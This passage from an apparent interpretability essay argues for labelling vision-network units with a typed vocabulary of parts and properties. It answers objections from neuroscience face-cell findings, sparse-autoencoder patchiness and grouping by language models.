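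The network also may not divide the world the way ontologists do. Taylor and Xu describe neurons in the macaque prefrontal cortex that respond to seemingly random combinations of objects and tasks. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) discusses evidence that "face cells" in the visual cortex belong to a general code for objects and are not simply face detectors. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) shows images for a neuron that is clearly not a corn detector, though it is hard to say what it does detect. People also lack words for much of what they see. When annotators compared objects for PACO, more than half of the differences in shape included something they couldn't name, so the researchers dropped shape.

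Worse, a typed vocabulary could make a wrong label look well tested. A unit that responds to anything dark, narrow and upright would fire on black legs but not on white legs, and rarely on black sofas or the bodies of black cats. Its four rates could exactly match those of the combination unit. The researcher would then label it "black leg", with an interaction of 0.65, even though it would respond just as well to a dark lamp-post.

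This last objection is right about the test, which can only compare the concepts the researcher puts into it. The researcher can address it by checking how the unit responds to different objects within each group. If the unit fires on most black lamp-posts but never on black sofas, then "black non-leg" isn't a single category for the network, and the label is wrong. A flat method doesn't allow this check because it has no groups and returns only the highest-scoring word.

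The examples from neuroscience are also less damaging than they first appear, because the types describe the human labels, not the network. A researcher who says that a unit detects black legs is making a claim about a part and a property, even if the network has no such categories. She can discover that the claim is false only by separating the two. The study of face cells also found that groups of neurons had recognizable patterns of activity for faces, keyboard keys and round objects, so familiar concepts may fit groups better than single units.

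There is similar evidence for sparse autoencoders. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) found that their features are much patchier than the regions people mark for the same concepts. At the finest spatial scales, the features had more than four times the relative variation of the human masks. When the researchers changed the autoencoder to take neighbouring patches into account, its features fitted the human regions better, so at least some of the mismatch comes from the autoencoder and not from the network. Patchy features therefore don't by themselves show that the network fails to represent whole legs or wings.

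The argument from language models is the most persuasive because asking a model is an easy way to get the links. But two researchers may group the same labels differently and report different counts unless they save the model's answers, and saving them produces a typed vocabulary anyway.

Full entries take time to write, which is a good reason to keep the flat list for searching. A researcher can score a layer against 20,000 ordinary words, then write full entries only for the words she plans to report and their closest alternatives. A layer of 512 units with one label each has at most 512 labels to report, and usually far fewer, because many units share a label.
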